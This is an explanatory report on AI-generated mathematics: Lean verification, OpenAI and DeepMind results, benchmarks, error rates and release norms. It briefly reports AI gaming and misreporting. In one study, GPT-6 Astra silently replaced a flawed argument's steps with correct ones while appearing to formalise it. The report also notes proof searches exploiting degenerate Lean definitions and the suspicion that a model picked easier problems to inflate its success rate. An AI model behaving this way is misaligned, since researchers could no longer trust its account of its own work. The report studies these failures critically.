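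Good scores in a few hundred cases are evidence, but not proof, that a construction works in infinitely many. DeepMind therefore sometimes passed AlphaEvolve's output to other systems. For one problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional construction that worked for many prime numbers. Deep Think, a version of Gemini built for long reasoning, wrote a prose proof, and AlphaProof translated it into Lean. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

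### Prose first, Lean afterwards

Systems that reason in prose can use any theorem in the literature without first finding or building a Lean version. They beat AlphaProof's contest result within a year. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad by writing prose proofs within the contest's time limits. Former medallists graded the proofs. Deep Think got the same score, which was officially certified.

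Without Lean, something else has to filter out bad arguments during the search. Liam Price, who dropped out of university, asks a fresh copy of a chatbot to criticise each solution the chatbot produces, and repeats this until the solution looks sound. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that he and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 728 in January 2026. Another AI tool, Aristotle, then certified the proof. Other systems, such as the one in *Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026), automate the criticism by combining several proof-writing agents with a verifier agent. *Bolzano* reports about 200 solutions from a run on about 3,800 open problems from research papers. The verifier is itself a language model, so its approval is much weaker evidence than Lean's.

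On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, which became GPT-6 Astra. They included solutions to three Erdős problems and new limits on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model generated the mathematical arguments and that people then prepared the manuscripts with its help. The model wrote a Lean certificate for each argument afterwards. These certificates allowed Lean to confirm the finished arguments, but OpenAI does not say that Lean helped find the ideas.

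OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. AI companies charge by the token, which is a fragment of text. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is the total for all ten solutions, but Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reads it as the cost of each. He also points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent money on without success. The figure also excludes the work of writing the manuscripts and the Lean certificates.

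Formalising a finished argument can be a large job. The system LeanMarathon translated two research papers on Erdős problems into Lean, producing three projects of between 3,988 and 14,592 lines (*LeanMarathon*, 2026). Another system, Aristotle, failed on both papers after tens of hours.

### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

Reports of individual successes cannot show how often AI systems succeed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, worked with Bloom on a fairer test called FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom chose problems he considered difficult and important from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. The set contains 68 conjectures, and a model must prove or disprove each one in Lean. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with no internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

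Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave the first scores on 1 September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra's two successes cost $218 and $247.

Astra also disproved problem 1, but the disproof cost $405, which was over budget, so it did not count. The problem dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The powers of two, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, have this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that for a set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

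Epoch made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Across all runs, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once, including problem 1. The runs cost more than $220,000 in total, but the 14 successful attempts account for less than $5,000 of that. A price per solved problem that leaves out the failed attempts therefore greatly understates the cost of discovery.

The Lean requirement makes the verdict dependable, but it can also penalise a correct proof. Prose authors can cite an established theorem in one line. If Mathlib lacks that theorem, a Lean author first has to prove it and any missing results it depends on. For example, OpenAI's May 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, took 18 pages in prose. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because one deep theorem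 was missing from Mathlib.

A model that found a similar argument during Epoch's test could use up its $300 budget rebuilding known mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability. The test therefore measures how often a model can both solve a hard problem and formalise the solution within that budget.

### Cost, reach and readability

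The published costs come from problems of very different difficulty, and most of them exclude failures, so they give only a rough comparison.

| Design | When the check happens | Reported cost | Reach | What people can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean during search | After each revision | About $10 for an integer-sequence conjecture; a few hundred dollars for an Erdős statement | Problems whose definitions and background are in Mathlib or easy to add | Lean code, sometimes with a prose summary |
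| Score during search | After each candidate program runs | A few dollars in model fees for one easy problem; more for harder ones | Objects that a program can measure | A definite object, though the code that found it may be obscure |
| Prose first, Lean afterwards | Once an argument exists | Roughly $2,000 in tokens for OpenAI's ten results, or for each of them, before formalisation | Any problem that can be argued in prose; certification still depends on Lean | A manuscript, plus Lean code |

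Proofs written in prose can cover the widest range of mathematics, and OpenAI's results suggest that producing them need not be expensive. But they have to be checked later, either by experts or through formalisation. Bloom complains in Quanta Magazine about AI-generated papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or is going to read. Searching with Lean avoids that backlog but favours fields where Mathlib is well developed. Tsoukalas and colleagues say their successes are concentrated in areas such as combinatorics, number theory and convex optimisation.

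Lean code is harder to read than a good manuscript, but an unfinished Lean proof can be easier to work with than an unfinished prose proof. The mathematicians who worked with AlphaProof Nexus could see which steps were missing and did not have to recheck the rest. A finished proof may still need a human explanation. Astra's disproof of problem 1 used a sequence of matrices, and Bloom found it more natural to rewrite the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. He describes his published account as a placeholder until experts write a full paper.

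## What does an accepted formal proof leave unchecked?

When a kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, apart from the small risk of a kernel bug. But people usually want to know whether a theorem in ordinary mathematical language is true, and whether the paper that argues for it is sound. A formal statement or proof is faithful if it means the same as the text it is supposed to translate. Lean checks only the formal version, so it cannot test faithfulness.

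### True theorems that nobody meant

Just as Mathlib assigns the zeta function a value at 1, it defines any number divided by zero as zero. Lean therefore accepts this theorem:

```
import Mathlib

theorem reciprocal_zero : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

In ordinary mathematics, no real number x satisfies 1/x = 0, but Lean accepts x = 0 because it defines 1/0 as 0. This does not make Lean inconsistent, since its division sign stands for a slightly different function from the one in textbooks. The danger is that an AI system searching for any proof of a badly translated conjecture may settle it using the case x = 0.

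Contradictory hypotheses cause a similar problem. Suppose someone wants a theorem about infinite sequences that decrease at every step, such as 10, 7, 4, 1, −2 and so on, but mistakenly declares the terms to be natural numbers, which in Lean start at 0. A sequence that starts at 10 can then decrease at most ten times, because it can't go below 0. No infinite sequence meets the hypotheses, so every conclusion about such sequences is true, even that they all start at 17, and Lean will accept a proof of it. One precaution is to require an example that satisfies all the hypotheses at once.

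In January 2026, someone claimed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, using a formal statement from a public collection. On the Lean community's chat forum, Skrivan said he thought the statement was wrong and remembered the collection as mostly AI-generated (Vergo and Skrivan, 2026). His first example was a quantity T, apparently the time for which a solution lasts, which the file declared to be a real number and therefore finite. Mathematicians have long known that smooth solutions exist for a short time, and the actual problem is whether they last forever.

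Mistranslation can also affect a whole library. In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Meta's paper counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised. Jack McCarthy, one of the Lean users quoted in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), could not find a single one of these without a fatal error. Meta had checked its translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI systems.

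### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which, like the Riemann Hypothesis, is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems. The equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed.

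The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. In statements A and B, a flow that starts smoothly and has no outside force acting on it stays smooth forever, in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats itself (B). In statements C and D, some smooth start and some smooth force lead to a breakdown in the same two settings. Because only C and D allow a force, A and C could both be true.

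OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove both statements C and D of the problem. In its solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without bound within a finite time while its total energy stays finite. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

A force f can easily be found for any flow by substituting the velocity and pressure into the equation and taking what is left over. But if the velocity grows without bound, f usually does too. The hard part was finding a flow whose large terms cancel precisely enough to keep f smooth. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inward while it grows longer and thinner. The proof also needs a uniqueness argument, because a breakdown in one solution would not settle the question if another solution with the same initial state and force did not break down.

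OpenAI gave the four statements to separate groups of AI agents. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents working at once, reached its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

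### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

OpenAI released a paper written in prose as well as the Lean code, and described the code as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two. They begin with a much smaller case, the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of it, in which p(x) factors as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and neither factor is negative. At x = 0 that product is −1, whereas p(0) is 1, and the factor x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), where the square cannot be negative and x + 1 is not negative in the given range.

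The researchers asked Astra to write the wrong argument as a Lean proof that compiles. Astra returned a valid proof that used the correct factors instead. Anyone who saw only the original argument and Lean's acceptance would conclude that the argument was sound. Revising code until Lean accepts it favours replacing bad steps, and nothing in the process requires an AI system to report the replacement.

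Lemma 8.6 in OpenAI's paper differs more subtly from the corresponding Lean theorem. The lemma concerns solving the equation Nφ = F for a function φ on a torus (a flat square whose opposite edges are joined), where N differentiates in the fixed direction (√2 − 1, 1). It bounds the size of φ and its first m derivatives using the size of F and its derivatives. The paper's bound uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean theorem's uses m + 5.

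The extra derivative comes from the way each proof adds up waves. A smooth function on the torus is a sum of waves, each with a pair of whole-number frequencies k₁ and k₂. Apart from a constant factor, N multiplies a wave by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, so solving for φ means dividing by that number, which can be small. For the frequencies 12 and −5 it is about −0.029, and dividing by it makes the wave about 34 times larger. The paper shows that the division enlarges a wave by at most a constant times its overall frequency, r. Taking m derivatives of φ multiplies the wave by up to m more factors of r, and each derivative available for F removes one factor. With m + 4 derivatives of F, all m + 1 factors cancel and three more are removed, so each wave is at most a constant times 1/r³. The number of waves with frequency near r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is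 finite.

The Lean proof bounds each wave by a constant times 1/r⁴. The sum of these bounds is also finite, but the proof requires F to have a fifth derivative. The Lean theorem therefore assumes more about F than the paper's lemma does, which makes it weaker. The calculation above supports the paper's version, and F has a fifth derivative anyway because it is smooth. Lean has not checked the lemma as written, though this mismatch does not show that the lemma is false.

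In a second case, the proof changed as well as the bound. Part of the uniqueness argument limits the effect of pressure at large distances. The paper's limit depends on the local size of the difference between two solutions, while the Lean version also depends on how quickly that difference varies. The paper cites a known theorem about Riesz transforms, but the Lean proof uses an easier fact instead, perhaps to avoid formalising the harder theorem. The code does not confirm that reason.

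Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That would explain the mismatches without any error in the paper, but OpenAI would then be conceding the main point, that the Lean code does not certify the written proof.

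### How much does the impossibility theorem rule out?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can always translate faithfully. Suppose a textbook lists polynomial equations and, for one of them, defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark assumes that n exists. If the equation is x + y = n, no such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, and a faithful translator would refuse to translate the remark. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation gives n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the remark as 4 = 4.

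The theorem takes any computable list of all polynomials with integer coefficients in k + 1 variables, where k is at least 9. One variable is n, and the other k are the unknowns. No program can decide, for every polynomial on the list, whether some value of n leaves the equation without a solution in natural numbers. This holds even if the program can use an imaginary device that solves the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program eventually stops. The device could settle the question for one value of n at a time, but if every value allowed a solution, the program would keep checking forever. More elaborate definitions of n make the problem harder still, with no upper limit.

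This is a worst-case result about a translator that must always answer and never be wrong. It does not show how often a translator will fail on real papers, where authors normally prove that an object exists before they use it. The theorem does not apply to a translator that may answer "I cannot tell", or to one that requires a proof of existence before it continues. Programmers deal with the halting problem in a similar way. For example, Lean requires that functions used in proofs provably finish, which also excludes some functions that would have finished.

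The failures in Meta's library and OpenAI's code are better evidence about current practice. The same experiments give some grounds for optimism. Comparing a paper with its code line by line is slow but possible, and Astra took less than four minutes to describe each of the two Navier–Stokes mismatches, although the researchers had told it where to look and still had to check its answers by hand.

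Errors in the prose matter because people learn from it and reuse it. An audit of OpenAI's ten-results manuscript of August 2026 found a lemma with a reversed condition. A lemma in *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (2026) shows how much can depend on the direction of one inequality. Parallel repetition means playing many copies of a cooperative game at once, and the players win all of them with some probability p. The lemma picks out a small set of copies such that, once the players have won those, they win each of the others with probability at least, say, 90%. The proof starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds any copy that the players have less than a 90% chance of winning, given that they have won the copies already chosen. Each addition multiplies the probability of winning the whole set by less than 0.9. That probability cannot fall below p, so if p is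 1%, the process stops after at most 43 additions.

If "below" became "above", the process would collect the easy copies and stop when only the hard ones remained, and the limit of 43 would no longer follow. An expert would notice the error and reverse the sign, but a student or an AI system might copy it. OpenAI's manuscript has a chapter on the quantum version of the subject, which *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* (2026) already cites.

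### A stronger result, not yet checked

OpenAI's theorem leaves open whether a flow can break down without an outside force, so even a perfectly faithful translation of statement C might have disappointed many mathematicians. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* explains that the solution uses an approach called "forcing". It also reports that most experts had been writing the problem without an outside force because they assumed it made no difference to whether a flow breaks down.

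On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that a flow can break down with no outside force at all. This is stronger than OpenAI's result, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says, because a force of zero is also smooth. The evidence is weaker for now, because the 79-page paper depends on a numerical calculation that the two had not released by 21 November, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*. Until the calculation is public, outsiders cannot check the whole argument. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* adds that they published before final editing because they feared that others would publish first.

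### Who deserves the credit?

Lean's list of axioms shows everything a theorem assumes, but not whose ideas led to it. Both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing flows that break down under a force. By 2023 the pair had produced a singularity for a version of the frictionless Euler equations, but their force was not smooth. Tao (2026) describes the strategy as repeatedly adding small, localised, rapidly varying corrections to an existing solution. The slower part of the flow then amplifies these corrections. According to Quanta Magazine, Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Clay problem, called the two men the heroes of the story.

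A more bitter dispute concerns Buckmaster and Alpöge, who announced a breakdown for the Euler equations under a smooth force 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour prompted its effort and that the pair were first to solve the forced Euler problem, but denies that its researchers or agents saw their work before it was public. However, Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's models, and the company could not rule out that de-identified data from that use had helped train the models it used. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a wider problem of trust, since researchers need to know whether they can safely discuss unpublished discoveries with a company's chatbot. Answering that requires records of data and conversations,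 which a proof does not contain.

### Should mathematicians accept a proof before they understand it?

Terence Tao's objection to the current use of AI in mathematics would hold even if every proof were correct. In *Math 2.0*, the slides for his October lecture, Tao (2026) argues that mathematicians built their institutions and incentives for a time when proofs were scarce. Solving an open problem was then a reasonable proxy for more valuable goals, because solutions were rare and usually took great expertise. AI has now made proofs abundant, and people can often get them without any expertise. Solving a problem is therefore no longer a good proxy for those goals, and Tao considers further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" actively harmful. The Indian Express reports that he compares open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore but are not destinations. Reaching them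 too quickly may leave the surrounding territory unexplored.

There is also a good case for accepting a certified proof at once. Hundreds of papers and books work out what follows if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, and their conclusions now hold unconditionally. Researchers can stop looking for a counterexample. They also know that an obscure argument is worth the months it may take to understand, which matters when AI systems produce more long proofs than anyone can read. Simplifying the proof is safer too, because the kernel can check every new version. Anthropic's shortened Riemann proof is still far too long for most readers, but there is no reason to think it can't be shortened further.

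Both positions can be right, because people can accept that a theorem is true without treating the work as finished. Finding people to explain the proof is the harder problem. If only the first proof brings career rewards and headlines, Tao's concern about incentives fully applies, because few people will spend a year making somebody else's proof readable. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world’s greatest mathematicians is on a ‘war footing’* that Tao fears young mathematicians may lose years of work to the rush.

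Tao thinks the risk is greater outside pure mathematics. In a talk on 16 October, he worried about people leaving problems to AI in power grids, air traffic control, drug development and chip design, according to ITHome's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来*. A solution in these fields can satisfy the mathematical model and still exploit something the model left out, and people who don't understand the solution are less likely to notice.

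## How often are AI proofs wrong when no computer has checked them?

Many AI-generated proofs have no formal version, so experts or other AI systems have to find the mistakes. The error rate for such proofs depends on the model, the difficulty of the problems and what people count. Suppose a system attempts 100 problems and claims to have proved 20, and 10 of those proofs are correct. It has solved 10% of the problems, but half of its claims are wrong.

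### Candidate solutions to Erdős problems

In early 2026, Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on 700 conjectures that Bloom's website listed as open. Aletheia, which is built on Gemini Deep Think, writes a proof in prose, criticises it and revises it. An AI check removed the weaker attempts, and mathematicians graded the rest. DeepMind reported that 200 candidates received a clear grade. The mathematicians found 137 of them (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid only for a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended. The other 13 (6.5%) correctly answered the intended question.

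These candidates had already passed an AI check, so errors were still common after filtering. Nobody graded the attempts that the check rejected, so the 68.5% is not the share of wrong proofs that it lets through.

Thirteen out of 700 is not a success rate for new proofs either, because only five of the 13 solutions were apparently new (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). In the other eight cases, the project found a solution that someone had already published. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* puts the number of new solutions at four.

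### "Solved" problems that were already solved

A few months earlier, OpenAI had confused finding a published solution with solving a problem. In October 2025 one of its managers, Kevin Weil, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. "Open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

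The mistake was about who had produced the solutions, not their logic. They were credited to GPT-5 but were already in the literature. OpenAI's later paper, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), lists the ten problems under previously published solutions. It also explains why the mistake is easy to make. At the time, the website marked 685 of its 1,105 problems as open, but Erdős's problems, and often their solutions, are scattered across many sources.

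Lean cannot prevent someone from mistaking a known problem for a new one. One of the Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved and Aristotle formalised in January 2026, number 397, had already been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

### First Proof

First Proof avoids the novelty problem by using statements whose proofs nobody has published. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions, most of them lemmas from their own unfinished papers, and posted encrypted answers. Anyone could work on the questions for a week before the answers came out. *First Proof* (2026) describes the task as the final and best-specified stage of research, when the question and its framework are already clear. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether AI systems can choose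 a good question.

OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems. The company at first believed six of the proofs were probably correct, but lowered this to five after outside mathematicians examined the answer to problem 2. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) also discloses that people chose among the model's attempts on some problems, so the result was not fully automatic. Aletheia did slightly better, with six solutions accepted by a majority of assessors, though experts can disagree even about a single lemma.

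Scientific American reported mixed reactions. Litt had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from publicly available models. Barreto thought the models had struggled, while another mathematician heard from colleagues who were "in shock".

The February round was an informal experiment. For the next round, the organisers tested and graded the systems themselves between March and June 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) lists four entrants: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that university teams built around publicly available models. Together they solved seven of the ten problems, according to *From Solvers to Research*.

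A third round followed in October. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt per problem. Two or three referees graded each submission from −1 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as correct. A system that declined a problem scored zero on it. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results, which the organisers released on 14 October.

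| Test | Problems attempted | Proofs claimed | Judged correct | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős survey, early 2026: Aletheia | 700 | 200 candidates with a clear grade | 63 valid, of which 13 answered the intended question | Mathematicians |
| First Proof, February 2026: OpenAI's internal model | 10 | 6, later reduced to 5 | About 5 | Outside experts |
| First Proof, February 2026: Aletheia | 10 | At least 6 | 6 | Majority of expert assessors |
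| First Proof, June 2026: four systems together | 10 | Up to 10 each | 7 | Referees |
| First Proof, October 2026: ProofCouncil | 10 | Up to 10 | 9 | Two or three referees per proof |
| First Proof, October 2026: GPT-6 Astra | 10 | Up to 10 | 7 | Same |
| First Proof, October 2026: MerLean | 10 | Up to 10 | 4 | Same |
| First Proof, October 2026: Siege | 10 | 5 | 3 | Same |
| First Proof, October 2026: Humanize | 10 | Up to 10 | 0 | Same |

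Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted proofs for five problems and declined five others. Three of the five proofs were correct. A mathematician who has to check every proof may prefer such a system to one that solves four problems but submits six wrong proofs.

The best systems have clearly improved. In February the leading AI companies got five or six lemmas right with unreleased models. In October a single system got nine right in a day. The problems were different each time, and three of the October systems could search the web, so the rise from six to nine is only a rough measure of improvement. Progress on famous open problems is more modest, and 63 of the 68 in Adamczewski and Bloom's test remain open.

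### AI systems as referees

AI systems can also look for errors in each other's proofs. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested this on 94 solutions to the twenty problems from First Proof's first two rounds. People had labelled 59 invalid and 35 valid.

Their system, OSVerify, divides a referee's work between two agents. One reads the proof in pieces and lists possible errors. The other decides whether each one is real and whether it invalidates the proof. The team expected this to help because confirming an error is easier than finding one. When set to wrongly reject at most 5% of the valid proofs, OSVerify caught 58% of the invalid ones. A simpler method, in which an AI judge gives 16 verdicts on the whole proof, caught 36%.

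Even the better method has a false-pass rate of 42%. On this set it would pass about 25 wrong proofs along with 34 correct ones. The team deliberately used weak models to imitate problems too hard for the referee, so stronger models should do better on the same proofs.

Stronger models still miss errors. Claude and GPT models reviewed an early draft of an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a statement about elliptic curves that had been open for more than 50 years. They reported no errors in 12 rounds of review, but OSVerify then found one. Shurui Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, also co-wrote the proof, so an outside test of the system would be more convincing.

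### Nine mathematicians and one proof

Expert checking worked well on OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a 10 × 10 grid with spacing 1, there are 180 such pairs. With a spacing of 1/5, points five steps apart in a row or column are one unit apart. Points three steps apart in one direction and four in the other are also one unit apart, because 3² + 4² = 5², so the number of pairs rises to 268.

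Larger grids allow more of these coincidences, but the gain is slow. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He expected the number of pairs to be less than n^1.01 once n is large enough, and likewise for any other exponent above 1. An internal OpenAI model used algebraic number theory to construct arrangements, for arbitrarily large n, in which the number of pairs exceeds n raised to some fixed exponent above 1.

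Nine mathematicians, including Bloom, Litt, Noga Alon and Timothy Gowers, checked the argument and published an explanation of it. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, many mathematicians consider the result good enough for a top journal because the method was new. The Lean version came weeks later and confirmed the argument, which the experts had already accepted.

This is a single case, and a favourable one, because the proof was 18 pages long, the problem was famous, and nine strong mathematicians were willing to drop other work to read it. Nine readers for each manuscript in OpenAI's October release would mean about 6,500 readings.

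### The release of 6 October

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on GitHub, in 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model wrote them during an internal evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough. On average, each result used as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

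The claims cover much of mathematics. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which now follows from a stronger theorem that Alpöge's verified proof established in November. Others claim a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems, and a faster theoretical limit for multiplying matrices.

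Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and an outdated citation among the changes. Infobae's later article, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), reports that some of these flaws had invalidated a paper's conclusions.

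Accounts differ on who found the sign error. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI credits an internal audit. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts.

A company representative said at the time that about half of the results had been released without full verification. By 29 November the repository listed a Lean formalisation for about 42% of the main results, and the number of withdrawals was still three. Some accounts give the number of manuscripts as 706 instead of 722, and OpenAI has not publicly explained the difference. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) calls 722 the "initial" number, so 706 may be a count from a later version of the repository. The three withdrawals alone would only reduce the count to 719.

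### What the withdrawals leave out

OpenAI has withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) and revised another 14, which brings the total to 2.4%. Both percentages are lower bounds on the share of manuscripts with errors, because OpenAI can withdraw or revise a manuscript only after someone finds a mistake in it. Few people have read much of the collection, and some manuscripts run to 200 pages. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 in number theory, found seven relevant, and told New Scientist that only one had a Lean proof.

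Closer reading finds more errors. Nie and colleagues used OSVerify to check 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field. It found a nontrivial mistake in every one, which human experts confirmed. All 11 main conclusions still held after revision.

An "error rate" therefore depends on whether it counts every mistake or only wrong main theorems. All 11 papers in this sample contained a real mistake, but no main theorem turned out to be wrong. The reversed condition in OpenAI's ten-results manuscript was the same kind of repairable mistake. The lack of wrong theorems is reassuring, but the sample was small, and it was not random, since the team chose papers with prominent claims. Even if 24% of all the main theorems were wrong, a random sample of 11 would contain none of the wrong ones about one time in twenty.

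Mistakes can also spread from one manuscript to another, as the sign error did. Xie's study of 38 prominent groups tracks which results depend on other unverified OpenAI manuscripts. As of 11 October, 19 of the 38 were labelled as having a Lean formalisation of the headline result, though Xie did not compile any of the code. Five more had only a companion result formalised. Andrew Sutherland, who later kept the log of checks on the Riemann proof, expects most of the collection to be correct or repairable, but he expects some errors, possibly serious ones, in the results without a Lean proof.

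### Why the failures matter

OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems, but it did not publish the ones its model failed to solve. According to Infobae, Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish them because "that is how open science works".

Data on the model's failures would help outsiders estimate how many of the published proofs are wrong. As an invented example, suppose the model writes a proof for each of 4,000 problems, and a reviewer passes every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones. If half the proofs are correct, the reviewer passes 2,000 correct proofs and 100 wrong ones, so just under 5% of the published proofs are wrong. If only 10% are correct, the same reviewer passes 400 correct proofs and 180 wrong ones, so 31% of the published proofs are wrong. Without data on the failures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which case is closer to the truth.

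The success rate may also depend on who chose the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected that the model had come up with the problems itself, because some were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. A model that picks its own problems could raise its success rate by picking easier ones. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

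### Rules for releasing AI mathematics

Before the October release, mathematicians had already asked for more openness. Sixteen researchers spent eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which appeared in June 2026. The International Mathematical Union, the discipline's global body, has endorsed it. The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* summarises its concerns. AI systems produce plausible arguments that are hard to distinguish from correct proofs, and they often fail to cite the work they draw on. Companies announce results in press releases without the information needed to evaluate them. Researchers who lack access to the best models, or refuse to use them, may lose jobs and funding. The declaration recommends that mathematicians disclose how they use AI.

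More detailed advice came from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted. The group had received more than 600 replies to its survey of mathematicians. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (29 September 2026), AGMAI first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use, then gives advice for companies that continue to do so.

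If a mathematician fully understands a result, AGMAI wants that person to publish it in the normal way and give talks about it. For results that nobody yet understands, it asks the AI company to search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas, write readable proofs and formalise as many as possible. The company should also release the prompts, the model's name, the time taken and the estimated cost. When it releases many results at once, it should explain how it chose the problems and how many similarly difficult problems its model failed to solve. The results should go into a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, and the company should help pay for the work of understanding them.

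OpenAI followed only part of this advice. It published many Lean proofs, some summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of computing use and the number of problems attempted. It did not release the prompts or name the model, and it put the results in its own repository. AGMAI has not endorsed the findings.

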